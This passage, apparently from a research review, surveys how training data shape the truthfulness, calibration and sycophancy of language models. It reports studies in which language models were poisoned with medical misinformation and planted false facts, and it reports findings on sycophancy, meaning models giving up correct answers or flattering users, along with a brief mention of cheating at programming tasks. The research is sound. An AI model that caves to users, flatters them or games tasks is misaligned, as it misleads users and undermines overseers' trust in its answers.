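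BM25 did worse than the best gradient-based method on these facts, mainly because of how the researchers used it. They subtracted its score for "Paris is in Germany" from its score for "Paris is in France", which cancels the word "Paris" and so favors any sentence that mentions France. When they ranked sentences by the correct statement alone, BM25 improved substantially.

### When shared words no longer help

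BM25's success on the earlier benchmarks depended on the questions and sources using the same words. Jiao and colleagues tested this by planting false facts in fine-tuning data. They chose 20 entities and replaced each one with a wrong answer in half of the examples where it was the right answer. For example, they changed Italy to Canada, so the training data stated that the cheese caciocavallo was created in Canada. After training, a model might then say that the Italian confectioner Pietro Ferrero died in Canada. The methods have to find the training examples with the same substitution, which share hardly any words with the question.

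The table shows the share of the correct sources that each method placed in its top 50, on this test and on the real-facts benchmark of Akyürek and colleagues.

| Model | BM25, real facts | Gradient similarity, real facts | BM25, planted errors | Gradient similarity, planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.63 |

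BM25 easily outperformed the other methods on the real facts, but some gradient-based methods beat it on the planted errors. In the largest model, gradient products without rescaling did not beat BM25, finding only 23% of the sources. Activation similarity did as well as gradient similarity in that model, at 63%, so the gradients may have added no information beyond what was in the activations.

Jiao and colleagues also retrained the models after removing the ten highest-ranked examples for each entity, then tested them on questions to which the original model had always given the planted false answer. With the largest model, the rate of false answers fell to 1% after removing the examples chosen by gradient similarity, 20% for activation similarity and 27% for BM25. The comparison did not include removing random examples, and retraining alone could have changed some of the answers, so the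 drop to 27% may not be due to removing the examples BM25 chose. But the gap between the methods suggests that gradient similarity was better at finding examples the false answers depended on.

A retraining test on the real facts supports the distinction TrackStar's developers drew between documents that state a fact and documents that affect a model's answer. Jiao and colleagues used LESS, a version of gradient similarity designed for models trained with Adam. In the largest model, LESS placed only 4% of the correct sources in its top 50, while BM25 placed 87%. Yet removing LESS's top ten examples reduced the share of correct answers to 29%, while removing BM25's top ten reduced it only to 39%. This evidence is stronger than tail-patching because it comes from removing the examples and retraining the model.

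These results are compatible with the low scores in *Under the Influence*. Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 5,500 short examples, of which roughly 1,200 contained a planted error. Each false answer therefore had a definite source that the model had learned from recently, and nothing else in the training data supported it. A real fact learned in pretraining can have thousands of sources, many of them indirect, and the model may have learned it long before training ended. The planted errors show that gradient-based methods can work when a fact has a small, distinct source, but *Under the Influence* shows that facts learned in pretraining often lack one.

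The planted errors are also closer to a learned habit than to a fact. No training example states where Ferrero died, so the model has to learn the substitution from other examples and apply it to a new question. The test is therefore more informative about systematic errors, such as repeating one source's mistaken terminology, than about how a model learns that Warsaw is in Poland.

### Training a model to find supporting sources

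An auditor may be able to check an answer using documents that support it, without knowing what caused it. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tried to find such documents even when the wording of the question gives little help. They used language models to help write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist, then continued the pretraining of nine open models on those articles. They then asked the models questions about the articles and tried to match each answer to its source article.

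Each article also had an "anti-document", which kept the topic and style but left out or changed the facts needed to answer the questions. A method that looked only for similar text would rank the anti-document highly, which counted as an error. Some questions were asked directly, while others were placed inside a role-play, surrounded by irrelevant text, altered by swapping many words, or phrased in a roundabout way.

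Li and colleagues trained a small network to give matching answers and sources similar scores, using articles whose questions were not in the final test. They compared it with the best of eleven text-search methods. The figures are the percentage of answers with a correct source in the top ten.

| Type of question | Best text search | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 55.7 | 77.2 |
| Swapped words | 39.1 | 44.4 |
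| Role-play | 42.9 | 62.5 |
| Irrelevant text added | 36.7 | 59.2 |
| Roundabout | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| **Average** | **37.3** | **52.2** |

The improvement is large, but neither approach worked well on roundabout questions. The main comparison also left out BM25 and gradient-based methods, so it doesn't show whether the network would beat them. And the network learned from thousands of answers whose sources were known. The developer of a model trained on ordinary web text has no such answers, and would have to create them by adding invented documents to the training data, then hope that the network works equally well on real ones.

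Li and colleagues say that a document's high rank doesn't prove that it caused an answer. Their test could penalise a method for finding a cause. Suppose an anti-document about an invented city repeats the city's name many times, making the model more likely to use that name in its answers. A good causal method should give that document some credit, but the benchmark would count this as an error because the document doesn't support the answer.

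### What it means for a document to teach a fact

"The document that taught the fact" has a clear meaning for an invented fact in a small fine-tuning set, but most facts learned in pretraining probably have no such document, because the model would still get them right if any one page were missing. In *Under the Influence*, the model often still got a fact right after the researchers had removed every sentence they could find that stated it.

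The phrase can still be useful if it refers to a group of documents and a particular purpose. Someone checking whether an answer is true needs documents that corroborate it, and a search engine will usually find them faster than an influence function. A developer who wants to change what the model says needs the documents that affect its answers, and the retraining results suggest that gradient-based methods are better at finding those. To show that a group of documents is responsible for a fact, the developer would still have to remove the whole group and retrain the model.

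The sentences that mention only one name are a problem for any attempt to sort training data by truthfulness. "Buenos Aires, October 23." is neither true nor false about the capital of Argentina, but it may make the right answer more likely. The same kind of sentence can also make other answers worse. Suppose a model gives each candidate city a score and answers with the highest:

| Question | Right answer | Highest-scoring rival |
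|---|---|---|
| Capital of Poland | Warsaw, 1.9 | Kraków, 2.0 |
| Capital of the Czech Republic | Prague, 2.0 | Warsaw, 1.9 |

If we now add sentences that mention Warsaw without saying which country it is in, and they raise Warsaw's score by 0.2 on both questions, the model gets Poland right and the Czech Republic wrong. Attribution would rate these sentences as helpful for the Poland question and harmful for the Czech one, even though they contain no false statement and leave the total number of correct answers unchanged. A developer who scored them only on questions about Poland would want more of them, so the target has to cover a wide range of facts for the scores to reflect the model's overall accuracy.

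## Do false answers come from false documents or from rare facts?

Fact tracing can succeed only if an answer came from training documents, and some false answers didn't. A model might answer that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis because that claim appears on many web pages, which a developer could find and remove. But it might get a little-known chemist's birthday wrong because the correct date isn't on any page, so the developer would have no pages to remove.

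### Falsehoods copied from the training data

*TruthfulQA* is the best-known test for copied falsehoods. Its 817 questions cover subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories, and some people get them wrong because of common misconceptions. *TruthfulQA* defines an imitative falsehood as a false answer that has a high probability under the training distribution. Larger models predict their training text better, so they should produce more of these falsehoods even as they make fewer other mistakes.

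The 2021 results fit this prediction. For the question of what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model's answer was only "You smash a mirror", while the largest model's answer was that you get seven years of bad luck. In another family of models, the largest was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. The best model gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

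The test was somewhat unfair to large models. Evasive answers counted as truthful, and small models gave more of them. The developers had also discarded questions that the largest GPT-3 model consistently got right. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which didn't allow evasive answers, and the trend appeared in models that weren't used to choose the questions. When the developers changed one to three words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. This makes imitation the most likely explanation, although the developers did not trace any answer to a document.

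The finding now looks specific to models trained mainly to imitate web text. At best, only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports 61.1% for its unmodified baseline, a model that had already been post-trained. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models for hallucinations, which are fluent false statements presented as fact. Larger models generally hallucinated less on tasks that called for an answer, but showed no such trend on tasks where they should have declined.

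Later work has found flaws in TruthfulQA itself. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that some of its reference answers are wrong or outdated. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. As the developers explain in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, many of the reference answers paraphrase one another, so a model that sees all the options can often pick the odd one out. They released a new version, but *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) found that six surface features still separated true answers from false ones fairly well. According to its project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. If a developer used such a test as the target for attribution, documents that merely teach a model to begin with "No" could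 appear to make it more truthful.

### Planting false statements

Controlled experiments give more direct evidence that false documents cause false answers. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a large training set with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, but they did as well as clean models on standard benchmarks. An attribution method that used those benchmark scores as its target would therefore have missed the harm.

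A planted falsehood doesn't necessarily affect every use of the fact. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), researchers continued training two open models on text that gave 12 countries the wrong capitals, showing each false statement 128 times. Each wrong city was the true capital of another country on the list, so a matching set of true statements mentioned each city just as often. The models therefore couldn't have simply learned to favour the names they had seen most.

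Both models chose the false capital in all 12 direct tests. In a guessing game that depended on the same facts, the Llama model gave the false capital in only 3 of 300 rounds and the correct one in 272. The Gemma model gave the false capital in 26 rounds and the correct one in 205. Each result comes from a single training run, but attribution based on direct questions would clearly have overstated the damage to the models' answers in the game.

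### Guessing where the data run out

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a lower limit on how often a model hallucinates even when all its training data are true. The limit depends on the monofact rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of documents.

If one document is removed from the training data at random, its fact is missing from the remaining documents only if it appeared exactly once. The monofact rate therefore estimates the chance that the next document will state a fact absent from the training data. A calibrated model has to give about that much probability to statements it wasn't trained on. If nearly all of those statements are false, and the model can't distinguish the true ones, most of that probability goes to falsehoods.

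The proof makes four main assumptions:

- Each document states at most one fact.
- The training documents are independent samples from an unchanging source and contain no false statements.
- There are far more possible false statements than true ones.
- Given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and each has the same expected frequency.

Let n be the number of documents, F the number of facts and H the number of possible false statements. With a probability of at least 99%,

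hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 F/H − √(6 ln(600)/n).

Miscalibration here is the gap between the probabilities a model gives to whole statements and how often those statements occur in real text. To calculate it, a researcher groups statements that the model gives similar probabilities, averages the real frequencies in each group, and measures how far the model's probabilities are from these averages.

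Suppose a million posts describe what people had for lunch, half of them state a fact that appears nowhere else, and there are a million possible false statements for every true one. If miscalibration is 0.05, the limit is

0.5 − 0.05 − 0.0003 − 0.006 ≈ 0.44.

At least 44% of the lunch facts that the model generates will be false. A model that only repeated its training posts would never hallucinate, but it would be badly miscalibrated, because it would assign no probability to the new facts that make up about half of future posts. For that model, the miscalibration term cancels the monofact rate.

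The result depends heavily on the fourth assumption. If unseen statements are equally likely to be true but some are expected to be much more frequent than others, Kalai and Vempala can prove only a weaker limit, in which the F/H term is multiplied by n. In the lunch example that term becomes 300, so the limit gives no information. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this version stops being useful once the training set is large enough. In the simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), hallucination did vary with the share of rare facts as the theory predicts.

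Kalai and colleagues extended the theory in 2025 to cover questions and "I don't know" answers. Their proof turns the language model into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The classifier must sort an equal mixture of valid statements and random errors. The model's error rate is at least about twice the classifier's, minus a term for miscalibration and one for the ratio of valid answers to errors. If birthdays follow no pattern, the classifier can't identify the right date for someone who isn't in the training data, so the model will get such dates wrong.

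For facts like these, the new limit is

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration.

The singleton rate is the share of the N training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, and E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. A birthday question has 364 wrong answers, which is too few for the earlier theorem because the term 300 F/H would be 0.82. The new limit works for birthdays. With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, it is 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18.

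The theorem concerns base models. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors, though it is not calibrated in this sense. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive post-training partly because most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing always has a better expected score. They treat errors in the training data as a separate cause that would push the error rate above their limit.

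Neither explanation accounts for every invented fact. Kalai and Vempala expect references to publications to appear many times in training data, so rarity should not force a model to invent them. Yet when Ravichander and colleagues asked 14 models for references to support false claims, the models invented between 33% and 78% of the titles they supplied. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be one cause.

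### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Post-training can cause hallucinations even when the examples are true. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and factual questions such as who founded a company. They asked the model each question 170 times, with different prompts and some random sampling, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally large sets of examples with different shares of unknown facts, and tested each copy on other questions.

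The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than familiar ones. When training stopped at the point where the model did best on a separate set of questions, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference. With longer training, the model memorised them and its other answers got worse. The table shows results for three kinds of training set. "Well-known facts" are those the base model had consistently answered correctly.

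| Fine-tuning examples | Accuracy, early stop | Accuracy, full memorisation | Well-known facts, early stop | Well-known facts, full memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts the model sometimes got right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |
| Unknown facts only | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight line to results from throughout training:

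accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the data that is familiar and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned).

Learning unknown facts therefore hurt the model about as much as learning familiar ones helped it. There was also a smaller harm on types of question that were not in the fine-tuning data, which suggests that the model learned to answer even when it lacked the relevant facts.

Replacing the answers to unknown examples with "I don't know" prevented the decline. When half the training examples were unknown, this raised accuracy at the early stop from 43.0% to 61.8% on the questions the model answered. But the model answered only 58.7% of the questions, so the share of all questions it answered correctly fell to about 36%, while the share it answered wrongly fell from 57% to 22%.

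Gekhman and colleagues used only one model and short answers. Later work offers possible mechanisms. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites two studies. In one, fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions in the same way that the unfamiliar training examples were answered. In the other, newly learned names became more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

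Like the sentences that mentioned Warsaw without its country, these examples could get negative attribution scores even though they are true.

### Rare facts also help with discoveries

One response would be to remove facts that appear only once, but this could also make scientific discoveries less likely. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) points out that a discovery is also a statement missing from the training data. The paper drops the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and adds a "frontier" of plausible candidates. If each candidate has a 20% chance of being true, a model that draws on the frontier should produce one discovery for every four falsehoods.

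They fine-tuned two open models to propose chemical formulas with given properties, varying the monofact rate from 0 to 1 while keeping the number of examples fixed. A formula counted as a discovery if it exactly matched a material added to a database after the training data ended. Discoveries rose steadily with the monofact rate, both in this task and in one that involved proposing changes to DNA sequences. Hallucinations also rose on unseen materials from the same period as the training data.

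Greater variety in the training data does not explain the result, because it held when every training set drew 10,000 examples from the same 5,000 combinations of elements. The result disappeared when the second stage of training went over its data three or five times, which made the models less well calibrated at high monofact rates. In the materials experiments, a "monofact" was a combination of elements that appeared once, such as iron and oxygen, rather than a single statement, so the experiments support the broader idea behind the theory more than the exact limit. They also suggest that a developer who wants a model to propose new materials may have to accept some hallucinations and check its proposals.

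### Searching the training data for the false claim

Ravichander and colleagues compared the two explanations more directly by searching training data for the claims that models had invented. They sorted errors into three types:

- **Type A:** the correct fact was in the data.
- **Type B:** the false claim was in the data, or the data contained something that was true only in its original context.
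- **Type C:** neither was there.

An error can be both type A and type B if the data contain both claims.

The balance depended on the task. When models wrote code that relied on nonexistent packages, between 38% and 72% of the invented names appeared in the text the researchers searched. Few of these seem to have come from false documents. In the examples the researchers read, the source was correct but the model used the name in the wrong place. The name often belonged to a file within someone's own project, a package no longer in use, or a program in another language.

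When models gave the wrong university for a US senator, the correct one was usually in the training data. When they described meetings between historical figures whose lives never overlapped, the two names rarely appeared in the same document, so the models had probably made the meetings up. When the better models summarised a text, 83% of their hallucinations came from misreading it, rather than from copying a falsehood or missing a fact.

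These results are only a rough guide to causes. OLMo was the only model in the code analysis with public training data, and it had the lowest share of matches, at 38%. For the others, the researchers searched collections that the models may not have used. They also did not retrain any model without the matching documents, so a match does not prove copying. The searches can miss documents that only imply the claim.

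Still, the errors about senators don't fit a simple choice between false documents and missing ones. The monofact theorem predicts errors about facts the model has never seen, but here the correct fact was available and the model had failed to learn or use it.

### Attribution cannot rank a missing document

Attribution ranks the training documents even when none of them caused the error. Suppose a model gives 3 July as the birthday of a little-known chemist whose birthday appears nowhere in the training data. The highest-ranked pages might be about other chemists, or other people born on 3 July. Deleting them could make that date less likely, but the model would probably give another wrong date instead.

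The influence formula can also score a document outside the training set, because it only needs the document's gradient. A developer could write a sentence with the chemist's real birthday and estimate how much adding it would help. But the developer would have to know the birthday first, so they can't use the formula to discover what is missing.

The monofact rate is more useful here because it describes a whole collection. Kalai and Vempala extend their theorem to several types of fact, so a developer could in principle compare birthdays with publications and see where a base model is most likely to guess. The developer would have to recognise the same fact in different wordings, and the comparison wouldn't show which facts are missing. For an individual error, the sensible first step is to search the data for both the false claim and the correct one. If the false claim is common, attribution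 can help find the pages to remove or correct. If neither claim is there, the developer has to add the fact or train the model to say that it doesn't know.

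## Which training data shape a model's confidence?

Training data can affect how confident a model is in its guess at a chemist's birthday, even when the birthday appears nowhere in the data. A wrong date given with 10% confidence misleads the user less than the same date given with 90%. Researchers measure confidence either by the probability the model assigns to its answer or by asking the model to state a number.

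### Calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy in groups of answers. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and calculates

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

The Brier score is the average of (f − o)² over individual answers, where f is the confidence and o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures.

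Suppose a model answers ten questions with the same confidence and gets six right:

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²)/10 = 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 | (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²)/10 = 0.24 |

If a model states a confidence of 0.9 but is right 60% of the time, training data that lowered its confidence to 0.6 would calibrate it without teaching it any facts. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to build such data. The developer samples ten answers to each question, counts how many agree, and measures how often answers with that level of agreement are right. On one set of hard multiple-choice questions, an answer that came up eight times in ten might be right only 35% of the time, so the model should learn to state a confidence of about 0.35.

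### Choosing a smooth target

Binned ECE is a poor target for influence functions because it doesn't change smoothly. Suppose a model gives a right answer with a confidence of 0.69 and a wrong one with 0.71. With bins of width 0.1, each answer has its own bin, and the ECE is (0.31 + 0.71)/2 = 0.51. If the confidence in the right answer rises to 0.71, both answers fall in the same bin, where accuracy is 0.5, and the ECE drops to 0.21. The gradient doesn't capture this jump because it only describes changes within a bin. The same change in confidence lowers the Brier score only from 0.300 to 0.294.

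The absolute value causes another problem. Its slope is the same size whether the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.01 or 0.5, and is undefined when the gap is zero. *h-calibration* (2025) tried training on binned ECE to correct the confidence of two image classifiers, and found no significant improvement on test images.

The Brier score is a better target because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning a model gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If an answer is right with probability q and the model reports confidence f, the expected score is q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f². Its slope with respect to f is 2(f − q), which is zero only when f equals q and grows in magnitude as f moves away from q. Log loss is also a proper scoring rule.

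However, the Brier score also rewards accuracy. For a group of answers with the same confidence f and accuracy a, it equals (f − a)² + a(1 − a). In the example, the score of 0.33 is the sum of 0.09 for poor calibration and 0.24, which depends only on accuracy. If new documents taught the model enough facts to get nine of ten answers right, and its confidence in each was 0.7, its Brier score would be 0.13. That is better than the perfectly calibrated model's 0.24, even though the newly trained model has an ECE of 0.2. A developer who uses the Brier score to choose data should therefore retrain the model and check ECE and accuracy separately.

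Another option is to smooth the bins. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a version of ECE that has a usable gradient because each answer belongs partly to several bins.

Wu, Hashemi and Srinivasa (2022), in *PUMA*, put ECE into the influence formula to find training examples that damaged calibration. They used 5,000 artificial data points in two classes, with 100 labels flipped. They then adjusted the trained model's parameters to reduce the effect of the harmful points, which lowered its ECE sharply. This shows the idea can work on a toy problem, but they did not retrain the model without those points.

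### Overconfidence after instruction tuning

Nearly all the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were well calibrated, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. Instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow requests, often makes calibration worse.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on multiple-choice questions. It measured each model's confidence in all four options, not just the one the model chose. The table gives results for three of the models and the average for all six, using the same plain prompt for both versions.

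| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned | ECE, base → tuned | Brier score, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 78.6% | 0.057 → 0.080 | 0.123 → 0.141 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 69.8% | 0.043 → 0.240 | 0.171 → 0.239 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 57.0% | 0.062 → 0.384 | 0.197 → 0.381 |
| **Average of six** | **68.1% → 71.8%** | **0.062 → 0.193** | **0.153 → 0.217** |

The Brier score got worse even though accuracy improved, so the damage to calibration outweighed the gain in accuracy. Putting the questions in a chat format added another 0.027 to the average ECE. The tuned models were also, on average, 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an answer when the chat presented it as their own than when it came from the user, depending on how the researchers asked.

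Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that instruction tuning made published models overconfident whichever data set their developers had used. But the size of the effect can depend on the data. When they fine-tuned the same base models on three public collections of instructions, ECE on the multiple-choice test came out as follows:

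| Base model | Alpaca | Tulu 3 mixture | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.134 | 0.096 | 0.071 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.113 | 0.050 | 0.038 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.343 | 0.341 | 0.353 |

For Mistral, the error was nearly twice as large with Alpaca as with OpenHermes, and for Llama it was three times as large. Accuracy differed by only about two percentage points. For Gemma, the choice of data made almost no difference. We can't tell from these results which examples caused the overconfidence, because the collections differ in many ways.

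Changing the loss often helped more than changing the data. Label smoothing trains the model to give a little probability to every token instead of all of it to the one that came next. With the same OpenHermes examples, it reduced Gemma's ECE from 0.353 to 0.016. An attribution method could still rank the documents by their effect on confidence, but a developer who only deleted the worst ones might miss a much simpler solution.

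Preference training may add to the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work showing that reward models, which score answers during this training, often give confident answers higher scores, whether or not those answers are correct. A model can therefore become overconfident without being trained on false documents.

### Tracing stated confidence with TracVC

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tried to trace the confidence that models state in words or numbers. They wanted to know whether it depends more on training text about the question or on text that merely talks about confidence. Their method, TracVC, works as follows:

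1. Ask the model a question, then ask it for the probability that its answer is correct.
2. Use BM25 to find ten training examples that share words with the question and answer, called content examples, and ten that share words with the request for a probability and the model's reply, called confidence examples.
3. Calculate the gradient of the loss on each example and on the whole exchange with the model. The example's score is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is their product after rescaling each to length 1.
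4. Compare every content example with every confidence example, and count how often each kind has the higher score.

The result is a ratio of wins, added up over all the questions. A ratio above 1 means that content examples won more often. Xia and colleagues used 4,817 questions from five test sets and searched the pretraining and post-training data separately. These are the results for three instruction-tuned models from the open OLMo family:

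| Model | Pretraining data | Post-training data | Both | Content examples' share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 44% |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 59% |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 54% |

Xia and colleagues conclude that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. They also found that OLMo2-13B had a higher ratio on questions it answered correctly, but the smaller OLMo models did not.

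This is a plausible account of overconfidence, but the evidence for it is weak. Xia and colleagues did not retrain any model without the examples, and they acknowledge that such scores are sometimes poor predictors of what retraining would show. The ranking of the two kinds of example also depends on how the scores are combined. For OLMo2-13B, content examples scored higher on average, even though they scored lower in most comparisons. For OLMo-7B, content examples scored higher in most comparisons, but the single highest-scoring example was usually a confidence example.

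The scores may not measure influence on confidence. If they did, they should change when the model's stated probability is left out of the exchange. When Xia and colleagues left it out, the combined ratios hardly changed, at 0.75, 1.41 and 1.17, though they treat this as a sign that the method is robust. The gradient covers the question, the answer and the request for a probability, so it may mostly reflect those. A contrastive target, such as log P("0.9") − log P("0.6"), would isolate the stated confidence.

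Word overlap affects the results twice. BM25 can miss a passage that demonstrates the same habit in different words. TracVC then uses only the gradient for the model's input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. That gradient is zero for any token that doesn't appear in the text, so only tokens that appear in both the example and the exchange contribute to the score.

The pretraining data that Xia and colleagues searched also differs from what OLMo 2 was trained on. They used an existing index of Dolma 1.7, a public collection of text. But *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 95% of the tokens in OLMo 2's main pretraining mix (3.71 of 3.90 trillion) came from another collection, DCLM-Baseline. Dolma 1.7 doesn't include DCLM-Baseline as a source, according to *Dolma* (2023), the Allen Institute for AI's page describing the collection.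 The two collections may share many pages, since both contain large amounts of filtered web text. But Dolma also contains Reddit posts, which were not a source for OLMo 2's main mix, so TracVC could credit a post that the model wasn't trained on. The match isn't exact for OLMo-7B either, since the original version was trained on a sample of Dolma 1.5.

The post-training results don't have this problem, because Xia and colleagues built their own index of the data each model used. These results rank the three models in the same order, so the mismatch alone doesn't explain the difference between OLMo2-13B and OLMo2-7B. But the mismatch does undermine any claim about which pretraining documents influenced the OLMo 2 models.

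Even a reliable ratio would not measure calibration, because a page about the right topic can still make a model overconfident in a wrong answer. OLMo 2-7B has the highest ratio of the three, yet *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) used OLMo 2-7B in its experiments partly because it was notably poorly calibrated after preference training.

### Changing the data and measuring calibration

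In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) used the method of Gekhman and colleagues to sort school science questions into those a Llama 3 8B model could already answer and those it couldn't. They then fine-tuned the model on six sets of equal size, with the share of questions it could already answer rising from none to all.

Calibration got worse as the share of known questions rose, and even a 20% share made it somewhat worse. The pattern also appeared on other test sets and in three other models. When the model trained on known questions, its accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps, but its confidence kept rising and eventually averaged over 85% for both right and wrong answers. When it trained on unknown questions, confidence and accuracy rose together.

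The same training example can improve one kind of truthfulness and harm another. Gekhman and colleagues found that learning unknown facts made a model less accurate on other questions, but here, training on unknown questions improved calibration.

Deleting 25% of the known questions improved calibration on one test set but worsened it on another, so deletion was not a reliable solution. Deletion also makes the training set smaller, whereas the main experiment replaced known questions with unknown ones, so the two experiments tested different changes. Wang, Shi and colleagues had more success keeping the known questions and penalizing overconfidence on them, which reduced Llama's ECE by an average of 57% compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

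Calibration can also change for reasons unrelated to the choice of examples. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) fine-tuned models for ten passes over the same data and measured how well their confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones. This measure, for which higher is better, fell by as much as 0.29 from one pass to the next. Calibration also differed significantly between runs with different random seeds. To test whether a group of documents causes overconfidence, a developer would have to train several models with the documents and several without, and stop all the runs at the same point.

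## Which training data teach sycophancy and other dishonest habits?

A model that can answer a question correctly may still give a wrong answer that agrees with the user. Tests of three open model families found that the models were, on average, about as sycophantic before preference training as after it. This suggests that preference data are not the only data to examine, although preference training is the usual explanation for this kind of sycophancy. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their ratings learns to agree.

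### When sycophancy appears

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which have between three and eight billion parameters. The developers of these models released copies from each stage of training, so Yang and colleagues could run the same three tests at every stage:

- **SycEval** asks questions about maths and medicine. When the model answers correctly, the user disagrees in a series of increasingly forceful rebuttals. The score is how often the model switches to a wrong answer.
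- **The opinion test** describes a user's background and beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two positions on politics, philosophy or language research. The score is how often it sides with the user, so 50% is neutral.
- **ELEPHANT** asks for personal advice. The score is how often the model flatters the user, for example by accepting a doubtful assumption or avoiding direct guidance.

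| Test | Model | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
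| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In every row, the fine-tuned model's score is at least 92% of the preference-trained model's. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

The 92% figure somewhat understates the effect of preference training, because the base models already scored well above zero. Tülu 3's score on the opinion test rose by 19.9 points from the base model to the end of preference training, with 7.2 of those points coming from preference training. Later training can matter too, since more than half of OLMo 3's rise on the same test (11.7 of 21.9 points) came from its last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. So the results are better evidence that human preferences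 aren't the main cause than they are that fine-tuning is always the main cause.

The pattern also depends on the kind of sycophancy. Fine-tuning increased flattery, but the fine-tuned models gave up correct answers less often than the base models did. SmolLM3 is a partial exception, because an extra stage between pretraining and fine-tuning cut its SycEval score to 24.5%, and fine-tuning then more than doubled it.

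Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reports a similar experiment on much larger models, with a similar result. Google DeepMind applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models behaved much like the released versions on tests that included unsafe answers, unnecessary refusals and cheating at programming tasks. The comparison does not separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of pretraining, and Google DeepMind does not extend the finding to other companies' models.

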